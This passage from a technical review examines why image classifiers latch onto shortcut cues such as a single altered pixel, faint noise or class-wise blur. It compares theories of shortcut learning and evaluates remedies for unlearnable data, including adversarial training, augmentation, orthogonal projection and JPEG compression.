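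### When a longer rule pays off

*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino et al., 2026) treats learning as compression. A learner has to describe a rule and then the labels that the rule leaves uncertain, and it selects the rule that makes the total description shortest. More data should therefore move a learner from a simple shortcut to a complex feature, once the complex feature shortens the description of the labels by more than it lengthens the rule. In the paper's partly artificial benchmark, networks changed features in the predicted order.

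Suppose a shortcut takes 100 bits to describe and is right for 95% of examples in a task with two classes. Encoding the labels then takes about 0.29 more bits per example. A complex rule that is always right takes 10,000 bits in total. The shortcut gives the shorter total description up to about 34,600 examples, after which the complex rule does.

If the shortcut is always right, however, it accounts for every label, so the complex rule never improves on it. This is consistent with the one-pixel cue, which is in every training image, and with Malhotra and colleagues' finding that networks learned much more about the pictures when a tenth of the training images lacked the pixel.

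### Gradient starvation

Gradient starvation is a proposed reason why training neglects other features once it has found an easy one. The term comes from *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), which analyses a class where one feature is in every example and another is in only some. The network soon uses the frequent feature to classify the examples correctly, then learns the rare one more slowly because little error is left to correct.

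A model with two features and two classes, y = 1 and y = −1, shows how this works. In every training example, the shortcut has the value 3y and the core feature has the value y. The model multiplies them by the weights w₁ and w₂, both initially zero, and adds the results. Multiplying this sum by the label gives the margin m = 3w₁ + w₂, which is positive when the answer is correct. With the usual logistic loss, log(1 + e⁻ᵐ), a training step of size η changes the weights by

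$$\Delta w_1=3\eta q,\qquad \Delta w_2=\eta q,\qquad q=\frac{1}{1+e^{m}}$$

where q is the probability that the model still gives to the wrong class. Both weights depend on the same q, and the shortcut makes it shrink quickly. The table compares this model with one trained on the core feature alone, with η = 0.01.

| Training steps | q with shortcut | w₂ with shortcut | q without shortcut | w₂ without shortcut |
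|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.44 |
| 1,000 | 0.010 | 0.46 | 0.10 | 2.18 |
| 10,000 | 0.001 | 0.69 | 0.010 | 4.57 |

After 1,000 steps, the weight on the core feature is about a fifth of what it would have been without the shortcut. If a test example lacks the shortcut, the model gives the correct class a probability of 61%, compared with 90% for a model trained without the shortcut. If the shortcut indicates the wrong class, the model answers incorrectly, with a margin of about −3.65.

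The model's predictions are still correct when the shortcut is merely absent, because the weight on the core feature is small but positive. Gradient starvation alone therefore does not make accuracy collapse here. A deep network has to build its core features over many layers, and may leave them only partly learned if the gradient shrinks early in training. Starvation could therefore do more damage in a deep network, but this small model can't be used to test that.

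Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, give a formal account for two classes and very wide networks, whose output is approximately a linear function of the weights. They use a singular value decomposition to split the training data, as the network represents it, into independent directions. Each direction counts as a feature with a strength s, and z* is the network's response to it at the end of training. Feature 1 starves feature 2 if

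$$\frac{d z_2^*}{d(s_1^2)}<0$$

so that making feature 1 stronger reduces the final response to feature 2. They prove that this happens when feature 1 is the stronger of the two and the features overlap slightly in the training examples.

These mathematical features need not match the cues a person would name. In the small model above, the shortcut and the core feature always occur together, so the decomposition would merge them into one feature. The definition also concerns the end of training, and Şirin and colleagues point out that Pezeshki and colleagues do not explicitly show gradients shrinking from one step to the next.

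Pezeshki and colleagues trained a network with 500 hidden units to separate two crescents of points in a plane. When the crescents interlocked, the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. When the crescents were moved slightly so that a straight line could just separate them, the network used only the horizontal coordinate. Longer training, weight decay, dropout and a different optimiser did not restore the curved boundary.

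If shrinking gradients are the problem, keeping the network from becoming too confident should help, so Pezeshki and colleagues penalise large outputs instead of large weights. They tried this on handwritten digits whose colour indicated the class in training but usually indicated the wrong class in the test. Accuracy rose from 23.7% to 68.4%, close to the 73.0% of a network trained on grey digits.

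This is weaker support for starvation than it seems. Wrong labels limited the digit's shape to 75% accuracy, while the colour was right for 80% or 90% of the training images, so an ordinary network could fit the training labels better by using colour. The new penalty lowered training accuracy from 91.1% to 70.0%, which is below what colour alone would give, so it evidently did more than add shape to a rule based on colour. Pezeshki and colleagues also chose the penalty's strength with access to the test conditions, as they did for the methods they compared it with.

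### Predictivity and availability

Both features in the small model always predict the label correctly, but the shortcut wins because its values are three times as large. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish a feature's predictivity, which is how reliably it indicates the label in the training data, from its availability, which is how easily a network can extract it. They object that "strength" in Pezeshki and colleagues' theory mixes the two.

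They generate data in which each can vary on its own. Every example has a shortcut value z_s and a core value z_c, drawn from bell curves centred on one side of zero for one class and on the other side for the other. The distance from zero sets the predictivity. They then turn the two values into a list of 100 numbers:

$$x=\alpha_s z_s w_s+\alpha_c z_c w_c$$

Here w_s and w_c are random vectors of length 1. Raising α_s makes the shortcut larger, and so more available, without changing how often it predicts the correct label. Availability can also depend on nesting, which passes a value through one or more random nonlinear layers that the network has to undo.

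The two values are partly correlated, so even an ideal classifier would make some use of the shortcut. Hermann and colleagues therefore measure how closely a network's answers follow each value, and compare that balance with the ideal classifier's. The difference, called the shortcut bias, is positive if the network relies on the shortcut more than the ideal classifier does.

When both features were right 90% of the time, networks preferred the more available one. If the shortcut was sufficiently more available, they preferred it even when it was less predictive. In one setting, where the shortcut was right only 85% of the time but was 64 times as large, the bias increased with the number of layers. Networks with nonlinear units were also more biased than linear ones, which showed little bias.

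Hermann and colleagues then tested availability in images. They drew a circle and a square whose colours carried the two values, and trained a ResNet-18 to classify the images. The larger the circle was relative to the square, the more the network relied on the circle, even when its colour was the less reliable cue. In photographs of birds pasted onto land or water, shrinking the background or removing its colour helped the network recognise birds against the wrong background.

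These manipulations matter because researchers need to measure a cue's availability independently of how much networks use it. If they call a cue available only because networks overuse it, its availability cannot explain the overuse. The size of a circle is an independent measure, but no comparable number exists for the availability of "cow" or "grass" in a photograph.

Hermann and colleagues also analyse a very wide network with one hidden layer, using its neural tangent kernel, a function that measures how strongly training on one example affects the output for another. A feature has the scale a, which represents availability, and the class average μ, which represents predictivity. They calculate how sensitive the learned function is to a change in the scale of each feature. In a linear network, the two sensitivities are always equal. With ReLU units, which replace negative values with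 zero, the difference between them has the same sign as

$$a_1^2\mu_1^2-a_2^2\mu_2^2$$

The network is therefore more sensitive to the feature with the larger product of scale and class average. In the team's data, a feature that is right 90% of the time has a class average of μ = 1.28, and one that is right 85% of the time has μ = 1.04. By this formula, the network is more sensitive to the less reliable feature once that feature's scale is about 24% larger than the other's.

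The formula gives only the direction of the preference. In the calculation, the sensitivities first differ in the ninth derivative, so a small change in scale may have only a tiny effect. The proof also assumes little variation within each class and replaces the ReLU kernel with a quadratic approximation. The proof does not cover the depth effect, for which the evidence is experimental.

### What makes one pixel available

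Predictivity cannot explain why a network learns the one-pixel cue instead of the objects. The pixel is in every training image of its class, but the image content is almost as reliable. Wu and colleagues report that a ResNet-18 trained on clean images fits 99.96% of them. The pixel must therefore be much more available than the objects.

A single pixel covers less than a thousandth of the image, which makes it harder for a network to learn as a cue. Its contrast partly makes up for its size. Searching for a pixel that differs strongly and consistently from the originals can be seen as selecting for both amplitude and predictivity. Changing more pixels strengthens the cue further. When Wu and colleagues overwrote three pixels instead of one, clean test accuracy under ordinary training fell from 15.56% to 9.74%.

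A dot's decisive advantage over the object is probably that detecting it requires less nesting, meaning fewer successive layers of processing. A filter in the first layer can respond to an isolated dot, whereas recognising a cat in different poses and lighting takes many layers. The object covers far more pixels, but a network cannot use most of that information until it has learned to combine them. This is an inference from the theory, because Hermann and colleagues did not test single pixels, and nobody has measured a dot's contrast and the difficulty of recognising a cat on the same scale.

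### Staying close to the starting point

Wu and colleagues offer another explanation. Networks with many more weights than they need tend to end training at a solution close to their random starting weights. If learning the pixel requires smaller changes to the weights than learning the pictures, training will reach that solution first and stop there.

As evidence, they measured the Euclidean distance between the current and starting weights. When training accuracy first reached 90%, the weights of a ResNet-18 trained on images with one altered pixel had moved much less than those of one trained on clean images. Error-minimising noise had a similar effect.

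However, the network also reached 90% much sooner with the pixel. Fewer training steps usually mean less movement, so the short distance could be a result of fast learning rather than its cause. Wu and colleagues continued training for 200 passes through the data, so a comparison at 90% does not show where the networks ended up.

A preference for small weights has better support in simple models. In the example with the values 3 and 1, a margin of 1 needs a weight of ⅓ if the model uses only the shortcut, but 1 if it uses only the core feature. In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trace shortcuts to standard training's tendency to find the largest margin for a given size of weights. Their models relied more on an enlarged shortcut than on a perfectly reliable feature, and memorised the examples where the shortcut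 was wrong. The final training loss was around 10⁻⁹, so the models had not simply got stuck at a poor solution.

The effect of fine-tuning a network on one-pixel images, after it has already learned from other data, is harder to explain by distance. The network trained on clean images classifies 99.52% of the one-pixel images correctly, so a very good solution is close to its current weights. Yet when Wu and colleagues fine-tuned such a network on those images, it ended up at a solution that generalised badly. They mention this in one sentence and don't give the resulting accuracy. Malhotra and Bowers saw something similar in networks pretrained on ImageNet, which also came to depend entirely on a planted pixel.

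Several things could move a network away from a solution that already works:

- **Remaining loss.** At 99.52%, about 240 of the 50,000 images are still wrong, and others are right with low confidence. The pixel offers a way to reduce the loss on all of them together.
- **Large training steps.** In their main experiments, Wu and colleagues trained convolutional networks with an initial learning rate of 0.1. If they also used it for fine-tuning, the first steps could have disrupted the existing features, and the pixel would have been the quickest way to recover.
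- **Weight decay.** With the settings of the main experiments, a weight that the loss no longer supports would halve in about 1,400 steps, or three and a half passes through the data. In a ResNet, however, normalisation cancels a uniform shrinking of a layer's weights, so decay may act mostly by making later steps more disruptive.

Wu and colleagues point to the loss surface, which is flatter around the solution based on the pixel. That flatness could explain why a network stays at that solution, but not why it leaves the one it started from. Fine-tuning with a small learning rate, with no weight decay, or with the early layers frozen would help separate these possibilities.

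Pretraining does protect against some other planted cues. *When Priors Backfire* reports that existing faint noises lose their effect on pretrained models. The difference could come from the pixel's higher contrast or from the training settings. For this reason, *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations* (2026) analyses fixed and trainable layers separately. A fixed layer can pass a cue on to later layers but cannot learn to detect it better.

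### Where in the network it happens

Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, measured how much each part of a network contributes to the damage that shortcuts cause. In one experiment, they blended a small handwritten digit into the corner of each CIFAR-10 image. The digit was random in the clean data but matched the class in nearly every image in the altered data. They fine-tuned four architectures pretrained on ImageNet and divided each into six blocks of layers.

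They then trained pairs of networks in parallel, one on clean data and one on altered data. The networks in each pair shared some blocks, so a block trained on clean images could be combined with later blocks trained on altered images, or the reverse. They used the error rate of each combination on clean data to identify which blocks make the network rely on the digit (encoding) and which lose the features needed for the picture (forgetting). The table shows each block's share as blocks are added from the input onwards, for the strongest and most frequent digit cue.

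| Block, from input to output | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, encoding | 2.4% | 10.5% | 26.1% | 45.6% | 15.7% | 0.1% |
| ResNet-18, forgetting | 0.2% | 0.9% | 1.8% | 2.0% | 19.3% | 76.1% |
| DeiT-Ti (transformer), encoding | 1.1% | 40.3% | 39.5% | 15.1% | 4.3% | 0.1% |
| DeiT-Ti (transformer), forgetting | 0.6% | 1.1% | 1.9% | 5.2% | 11.0% | 80.6% |

Tsoy and Konstantinov conclude that shallow layers mostly encode the cue and deep layers mostly forget core features. Encoding came before forgetting in every architecture, but "shallow" describes the transformer better than the convolutional networks. In the convolutional networks, the fourth block contributed most. In a dataset of faces, where the cue was the link between gender and hair colour, the fifth block contributed most in all four architectures.

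No single block of the ResNet-18 explained the whole effect. When only one block at a time came from the network trained on altered data, the blocks' separate contributions to forgetting added up to only about 11%. The other blocks could evidently compensate for one damaged block but not for several.

"Forgetting" is also a strong word for what happens in the last block, a single linear layer. When only this layer learned from clean images, 76.1% of the increase in error disappeared. Most of the useful features must still have been present in the ResNet-18, though its final layer did not use them properly.

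The digit raised the ResNet-18's error rate from 4.3% to 25.3%, less than the one-pixel shortcut did. Wu and colleagues showed that when a network was trained from scratch on images with the one-pixel shortcut, the output of its first convolution already contained less of the picture. Tsoy and Konstantinov likewise found that the first layer begins to encode the cue when training starts from scratch. A cue that is readable in the first layer may therefore do damage earlier in a network that has not yet learned anything else.

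### Training as a game between examples

Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, model how the balance between a shortcut and a core feature changes during training. They treat each training example as a player with two strategies, depending on whether its gradient mainly strengthens a part of the network that detects the core feature or a part that detects the shortcut. The player's payoff is the reduction in its own loss. Strategies with higher payoffs spread, and occasional random switches act as mutations.

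All training examples change the same network, so the benefit of pushing it towards a particular feature depends on what the other examples do. If the network has learned the shortcut first, an example that pushes towards the core feature brings little benefit while most others push towards the shortcut. Pushing towards the core feature can bring the most benefit when all the examples do it, but the shortcut is safer when the other examples push in different directions.

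Li and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, training on the whole dataset at every step leads all examples to the shortcut strategy as mutations become rare. They also prove that training on small random batches leads all examples to the core strategy if the dataset is large enough. This happens because some batches, by chance, contain mostly examples with the core strategy, which then do well together even if they are a minority in the whole dataset. Another theorem links randomness in the training steps to less reliance on the shortcut, and strong noise in the images to more reliance on it.

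Their experiments use coloured digits. Colour accounted for 25.43% of the variation in the images and digit class for 16.61%, which fits their claim that networks first learn the features with the most variance. After training on the whole dataset at once, the examples' gradients separated by colour. After training with batches of 128, they separated by digit class. Test accuracy was 97.10% with the whole dataset and 98.06% with batches, but the test colours followed the same pattern as in training, so this small difference is weak evidence that training with batches reduced reliance on colour.

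The proofs also assume much of the structure they are meant to explain, including separate parts of the network for the two features. To support this assumption, Li and colleagues retrained the last layer of one network with a penalty that favours few connections. Three of its 32 neurons were enough to detect the digit class and a different one to detect the colour, but the penalty itself encourages this kind of separation.

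More importantly, the theory assumes that the shortcut alone cannot classify the whole training set, so the network has to memorise noise to classify the remaining images. But the one-pixel cue can classify nearly every training image. Wu and colleagues also trained most of their networks in batches of 128, and these still relied on the pixel rather than the rest of the image. The theory may describe a shortcut such as grass behind cows, which fails when a cow stands elsewhere, but it does not explain the collapse caused by a pixel that is always present.

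### Small cues and faint cues

The explanations differ in what they predict if someone makes a cue fainter, or confines it to fewer pixels with the same contrast.

| Explanation | Fainter cue | Fewer pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Simplicity bias | As simple as before | As simple as before |
| Compression | No direct effect | May have a shorter description |
| Gradient starvation | Weaker | Weaker |
| Availability | Weaker | Weaker, unless the cue becomes easier to extract |
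| Small weights or a short distance | Weaker, because it needs larger weights | Weaker, for the same reason |
| Evolutionary game | Weaker at the start, because it has less variance | Weaker at the start |

None of these explanations predicts that networks will learn faint cues more readily than strong ones. Under simplicity bias, a network can rely on a faint cue over others if it is simple enough, but its faintness doesn't help. The other explanations that involve amplitude predict that larger changes are easier to learn. Error-minimising noise is faint only to keep the pictures usable, and halving its amplitude made it less effective.

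Locality has slightly more support. Under the compression account, a rule about one pixel could be very short. The search for the one-pixel shortcut has 8,192 candidates per class, so 13 bits are enough to name one, while an arbitrary pattern of ups and downs across all 3,072 values would take 3,072 bits. But these bit counts are for descriptions written in pixels, and a network's weights may represent the same rules quite differently. Convolutional filters also make some local cues easy to extract, though that advantage comes from the architecture and applies equally to a blur that covers the whole image.

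Most of these explanations predict a preference for cues that are reliable and easy to extract. Either a single pixel or a pattern spread over the whole picture can meet both conditions.

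## What removes a cue, and what that reveals

If a network relies on a cue, disrupting that cue during training should raise the network's accuracy on clean images. Researchers designed most of the methods below to make unlearnable data usable again. Each method disrupts some kinds of cue but not others, so its success or failure indicates which kind the network was using.

### Adversarial training

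In adversarial training, an inner search usually changes each value in an image by up to 8/255. Wu and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 this way and tested it on clean images. Its accuracy was 82.72% after training on clean data, 83.02% with error-minimising noise and 11.08% with the one-pixel shortcut (OPS). Adversarial training undid all the harm from the noise but did not help against the pixel. A change of 8/255 can reverse all of the noise, but less than a twentieth of the average change to the pixel's most altered colour value.

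Adversarial training even made OPS slightly more harmful, lowering accuracy below the 15.56% reached with ordinary training. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues saw the same effect with their ResNet-18, whose accuracy fell from 15.35% to 11.77%, and more clearly with a vision transformer, where it fell from 21.58% to 10.17%. A likely reason is that the search for adversarial perturbations disrupts many faint features that help a network recognise objects, but leaves the pixel as reliable as before.

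An ℓ2 limit works differently because the search can concentrate the whole change on a few values. Wu and colleagues tried three such budgets.

| ℓ2 budget | Clean images | Error-minimising noise | OPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.01% | 19.58% | 15.56% |
| 0.5 | 87.68% | 71.00% | 43.26% |
| 1 | 82.58% | 81.75% | 50.29% |
| 2 | 73.45% | 74.51% | 73.70% |

Changing every value by 8/255 gives an ℓ2 norm of 1.74, more than three times the table's smallest budget of 0.5. Yet the 0.5 budget worked far better against the pixel, because the search can concentrate the whole change there and move each of the pixel's three colour values by 0.29. The largest possible OPS change has a norm of 1.73, so a budget of 2 is always enough to restore the original pixel. At that budget, OPS no longer does any harm, but accuracy is about 20 points lower than with ordinary training on clean images.

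### How large the budget has to be

Adversarial training can work against faint noise even when its perturbation budget is smaller than the noise. In *Detection and Defense of Unlearnable Examples*, Zhu, Yu and Gao (2024) added error-minimising noise of up to 8/255 to CIFAR-10 and varied this budget, training without data augmentation.

| Training budget | 0 | 2/255 | 3/255 | 4/255 | 6/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
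|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean test accuracy | 10.09% | 10.13% | 18.64% | 69.92% | 76.53% | 72.13% | 61.70% |

Most of the recovery happens between 3/255 and 4/255. Beyond 6/255, accuracy falls again because the search also disrupts useful features.

Zhu and colleagues prove that adversarial training can fail if the noise is large enough. If noise of size ε can make a dataset linearly separable, noise of size ε + η can keep it separable even when adversarial training may change every pixel value by up to η, because those changes can reduce the noise by at most η at each value. On CIFAR-10, random class-wise noise of 8/255 lets a linear model classify 49,963 of the 50,000 training images correctly. Zhu and colleagues use this to explain an earlier finding that adversarial training with changes of up to 8/255 failed against noise of 16/255.

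The theorem guarantees only that some suitable noise exists, so it does not predict the turning point in the table. Adversarial training with a budget of 4/255 should leave at least half of the 8/255 noise. A linear model can classify 99.87% of CIFAR-10 images with error-minimising noise of 4/255, but the adversarially trained network still recovered to 69.92% accuracy.

Some researchers design noise to survive adversarial training. For one such method, Robust Error-Minimization, Sadasivan and colleagues measured 48.16% accuracy at the training budget the noise was made for, 4/255, but 78.71% at 8/255. *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimisation* (2025) reports 74.5% under adversarial training for a newer method, 21.5 points below training on the original images. This implies 96% accuracy for the original images, which is more typical of ordinary training, so part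 of the gap is probably there because adversarial training normally lowers accuracy.

### Hiding or moving the pixel

Data augmentation gives nearly the opposite result. Wu and colleagues tested three stronger kinds besides the usual crops and flips. Cutout blanks out a randomly placed square, RandAugment applies random operations such as rotations and colour changes, and Mixup blends pairs of images and their labels. The table also includes CIFAR-10-S, a dataset that combines the OPS pixel with error-minimising noise.

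| Training method | OPS | Error-minimising noise | CIFAR-10-S | Clean images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crops and flips only | 15.56% | 19.58% | 16.67% | 94.01% |
| Mixup | 33.13% | 38.18% | 23.23% | 94.75% |
| Cutout | 61.68% | 25.83% | 24.38% | 94.77% |
| RandAugment | 71.18% | 51.66% | 39.62% | 94.91% |
| RandAugment and Cutout | 79.70% | 36.26% | 33.85% | 94.86% |
| Adversarial training (8/255) | 11.08% | 83.02% | 10.61% | 82.72% |
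| Adversarial training and Cutout | 24.60% | 84.24% | 23.78% | 84.58% |
| Adversarial training and RandAugment | 44.86% | 85.06% | 46.23% | 85.50% |

In its usual CIFAR-10 setting, Cutout masks a square 16 pixels wide, which covers up to a quarter of the image. It hides any given pixel at most a quarter of the time. When it hides the cue pixel, though, the network has to classify the image by something else, as networks did when Malhotra and colleagues left the pixel out of some training images. The same square leaves at least three-quarters of a noise pattern visible. RandAugment moves the pixel and changes its colour, and the OPS cue consists only of the pixel's position and colour.

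Adding Cutout to RandAugment helped against OPS but lowered accuracy on the noisy images from 51.66% to 36.26%. Cutout's square hides part of the object but leaves the noise intact elsewhere, which may make the noise relatively more useful. Adding adversarial training to Cutout or RandAugment made the results for OPS much worse, as one would expect if adversarial training makes the network rely more on the pixel.

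In a 2026 retest with data augmentation, Zhang and colleagues found that a ResNet-18 trained on OPS images reached 32.88% accuracy on CIFAR-10. On 100 ImageNet classes it reached 56.86%, compared with 63.42% after training on clean images, so the pixel lowered accuracy only a little on ImageNet.

More pixels make the cue harder to hide. Wu and colleagues overwrote up to four per image.

| Pixels overwritten | Crops and flips only | Mixup | Cutout | RandAugment |
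|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.56% | 33.13% | 61.68% | 71.18% |
| 2 | 15.24% | 9.99% | 39.99% | 46.45% |
| 3 | 9.74% | 9.94% | 25.42% | 34.66% |
| 4 | 9.71% | 10.02% | 20.15% | 33.51% |

A single square cannot cover two pixels that are far apart, and either pixel may be enough to indicate the class. Extra pixels make the change easier for people to notice.

CIFAR-10-S is redundant in a different way, because it has two cues and a method that disrupts one usually leaves the other intact. None of the methods raised accuracy above 46.23%. A method that fails may therefore still have removed a cue that the network would otherwise have used.

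### Locality and amplitude

Wu and colleagues explain these results by distinguishing local from global cues. In their account, adversarial training weakens global cues because it acts on the whole image, while Cutout weakens local cues because it acts on one area. But their local cue, the pixel, is also stronger than their global cue, the faint noise. The class-wise blur (CUDA) helps separate the effect of a cue's extent from that of its amplitude because it is both global and strong.

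| Cue | Area | Amplitude | Ordinary training | Adversarial training (8/255) | Cutout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error-minimising noise | Whole image | Low | 19.58% | 83.02% | 25.83% |
| OPS | One pixel | High | 15.56% | 11.08% | 61.68% |
| CUDA | Whole image | High | 18.48% | 32.85% | 25.80% |

The blur figures come from Sadasivan and colleagues, who used different training settings, but the contrasts are large. Cutout works only against the single-pixel cue, so its success depends on the cue being local. Adversarial training with an ℓ∞ limit fully removes only the faint cue, so its success depends on amplitude. The ℓ2 experiments support this, because a search that could change the pixel by a large amount removed the OPS cue. The comparison still lacks a single-pixel cue limited to a change of 8/255, which adversarial training should also remove.

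### Projecting out what a linear model finds

Sandoval-Segura and colleagues propose a remedy for cues that a linear model can find. Their method, orthogonal projection, needs no clean images:

1. Train a linear model to classify the altered images. For CIFAR-10, this gives ten lists of 3,072 weights, one for each class.
2. Find a set of perpendicular directions Q, each of length 1, that covers the same ten-dimensional space as the weights.
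3. Remove from every image the part that lies along those directions.
4. Train an ordinary network on what remains.

If each column of X is an image, the third step is

$$X_r = X - QQ^\top X$$

Images made of two numbers are enough to show how this works. The first number is a planted cue, and the second comes from the picture.

| Class | Altered images | After projection |
|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 2) and (3, −2) | (0, 2) and (0, −2) |
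| B | (−3, 1) and (−3, −1) | (0, 1) and (0, −1) |

A linear model can classify these images by the sign of the first number. The second number is as often positive as negative in both classes, so the model gives it no weight. The projection therefore removes the direction (1, 0), which sets the first number to zero. No straight boundary separates the remaining points, but a network can learn that the second number is further from zero in class A. This rule also works on clean images, which lack the cue.

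Suppose the cue is 3 or −3 with equal probability in class A, and 1 or −1 with equal probability in class B. Its average is zero in both classes, so a linear model gives it no weight and the projection leaves it in place. A network can still use the cue's magnitude to tell the classes apart.

Autoregressive noise has the same symmetry, and the projection fails against it. The table compares the results for a ResNet-18 with those of adversarial training. The last column gives the linear model's accuracy on the altered training images.

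| Training images | No remedy | Adversarial training | Projection | Linear model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 94.37% | 87.16% | 90.16% | 53.94% |
| OPS | 15.35% | 11.77% | 87.94% | 100% |
| Error-minimising noise, class-wise | 14.49% | 85.56% | 89.98% | 100% |
| Error-minimising noise, sample-wise | 24.56% | 85.64% | 65.17% | 100% |
| Synthetic patches | 25.75% | 86.18% | 87.99% | 100% |
| Error-maximising noise | 7.96% | 85.32% | 14.74% | 62.40% |
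| Autoregressive noise | 13.77% | 84.09% | 13.03% | 53.97% |
| Neural Tangent Generalization Attacks | 40.78% | 84.85% | 82.21% | 31.48% |
| CIFAR-10-S | 20.11% | 12.22% | 39.43% | 100% |

The linear model did no better on autoregressive noise than on clean images, and its weights looked similar in both cases. The projection therefore removed ten directions of ordinary image content and left the noise in place. With OPS, the directions captured the overwritten pixels, and removing them brought accuracy close to the level for clean images treated the same way.

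The linear model's accuracy does not fully predict how well the projection works. The model correctly classified only 31.48% of the images altered by Neural Tangent Generalization Attacks, a lower share than for clean images, yet the projection worked well on them. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues call this surprising but do not explain it. They also describe the noise in CIFAR-10-S as class-wise, while their tables mark it as sample-wise. The low result of 39.43% on that dataset would make more sense if the noise were sample-wise, because the projection almost completely removes class-wise noise and the pixel when each occurs alone.

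Subtracting each class's average image from all its members is simpler, but it left accuracy at 12.62% for OPS and 13.05% for the patches. Subtracting a different image from each class adds a new class-wise pattern, and it turns the constant OPS pixel into a zero that is just as easy to recognise. The projection avoids this problem by removing the same directions from all images.

The projection can also destroy useful information. A ResNet-18 trained on clean CIFAR-100 images reached 74.14% accuracy without the projection and 26.78% with it. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues point out that the projection removes one dimension per class, but 100 dimensions are only about 3% of an image's 3,072. Their content probably matters more than their number. When the images had random class-wise noise, accuracy after projection was 51.23%, nearly twice as high as for clean images. The linear model could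 apparently classify those images by the noise, so the projection removed less of the original image content.

### Compression and greyscale

In *Image Shortcut Squeezing*, Liu and colleagues showed that simple compression is enough to counter many faint cues. It restored CIFAR-10 accuracy to an average of 81.73% across twelve kinds of unlearnable data. They mainly used greyscale conversion, which works against low-frequency noise, and JPEG, which works against high-frequency noise. The better choice depends on the kind of surrogate model that produced the noise.

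Greyscale replaces the three colour values of each pixel with one brightness value, so it removes any cue that exists only in the differences between colours. Sadasivan and colleagues found that it raised accuracy on Robust Error-Minimization noise to 70.76%, but the blur, which does not depend on colour, remained effective.

JPEG first separates brightness from colour and cuts the image into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels. As *MetaCloak-JPEG* (2026) explains, it then converts each block into frequencies, divides each frequency's strength by a number from a table, and rounds the result. The numbers are larger for high frequencies, so rounding removes more of the fine detail. Suppose a frequency has a strength of 90 and noise raises it to 95. If the table's number is 40, the results are 2.25 and 2.375, which both round to 2, so the noise disappears. If it is 4, the results are 22.5 and 23.75, which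 round to 23 and 24, so the noise survives.

Rounding also adds errors. *When and Where do Data Poisons Attack Textual Inversion?* (2025) examined this for noise meant to disrupt image generators. Before compression, the changes to pixel values clustered around two extremes. After strong JPEG compression, they followed a bell curve, much like random errors. Such errors would not indicate an image's class, which may partly explain why compression helps classifiers.

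Zhu and colleagues tested this method on individual kinds of noise. Accuracy was 85.24% for error-minimising noise and 85.11% for autoregressive noise, which defeats orthogonal projection. Autoregressive noise depends on an exact relation between neighbouring pixels, and rounding each frequency separately probably breaks that relation. Accuracy was only 67.11% for a grid of sixteen flat blocks. On CIFAR-10, each block is eight pixels wide, so it fits exactly into one JPEG block and changes only the lowest frequency there.

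Kim and Sandoval-Segura argue that JPEG is a poor tool for diagnosing which frequencies held the cue, because it processes each block separately and adapts its rounding to human vision. They instead removed chosen frequencies directly.

### Sharpening the blurred images

Sadasivan and colleagues described CUDA as robust to many training methods, including some they designed to defeat it. Adversarial training reached 44.40% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when each pixel value could change by at most 4/255, 32.85% at 8/255 and 19.32% at 16/255. The best result with an ℓ2 limit was 51.19%. Mixup, Cutout and CutMix all stayed below 27%.

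Sadasivan and colleagues tested a countermeasure that searched during training for filters that might reverse the blur of each class. It reached at most 46.21% accuracy. They argue that nobody can reverse the blur without the secret filters or the original images. But a trainer only needs to make the blurs less useful as a cue, which does not require recovering the originals.

Kim and Sandoval-Segura do this in two steps. They first sharpen each image with a filter close to

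$$\begin{pmatrix}0&-0.375&0\\-0.375&2.5&-0.375\\0&-0.375&0\end{pmatrix}$$

The random version varies the five nonzero weights from image to image, then removes the high frequencies. For CIFAR-10, it keeps the lowest 30% along each side of the frequency grid, or about 9% of all frequencies.

| Treatment of the blurred images | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.25% | 17.33% | 2.68% |
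| Fixed sharpening | 26.48% | 23.82% | 5.04% |
| Random sharpening | 29.01% | 27.27% | 6.34% |
| Removing high frequencies | 37.48% | 21.06% | 40.84% |
| Fixed sharpening, then removing high frequencies | 72.60% | 50.87% | 42.58% |
| Random sharpening, then removing high frequencies | 78.53% | 53.33% | 43.08% |

On the two CIFAR datasets, neither step is enough alone. On ImageNet-100, removing high frequencies accounts for nearly all of the improvement, and the full treatment is only three points better than the best adversarial training result, 40.08%. Kim and Sandoval-Segura chose how many frequencies to keep by comparing accuracy on clean test images, which someone with only blurred images to train on could not do.

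The earlier one-dimensional example of a mild and a stronger blur shows why the cut-off matters. Their gains at the highest frequency, relative to the lowest, were 0.67 and 0.25. If only the lowest 30% of frequencies remain, the gains at the highest remaining frequency are 0.93 and 0.85, so the classes are much more alike but still differ. A lower cut-off would remove more of the difference, but a 10% cut-off leaves only about 3 × 3 frequencies per colour in a CIFAR image.

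Larger images avoid this dilemma. Keeping 5% on ImageNet-100 leaves 11 × 11 frequencies, and the shortest remaining wave is about 40 pixels long, so a filter nine pixels wide affects all the remaining waves almost equally. When Kim and Sandoval-Segura kept 20%, which includes waves as short as ten pixels, accuracy without sharpening fell to 4.14%.

They credit random sharpening with breaking the link between blur and label. But randomness cannot be the main reason, because fixed sharpening works nearly as well, even though it treats every class alike and leaves the differences between them in place. Sadasivan and colleagues also added random blurs during training, which lowered accuracy to 9.2% and 13.37%. Sharpening may help mostly by making the training images more like the clean test images, so that the network no longer associates normal sharpness with one particular class. Swapping the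 blurs on test images after the treatment would show whether the network still uses them.

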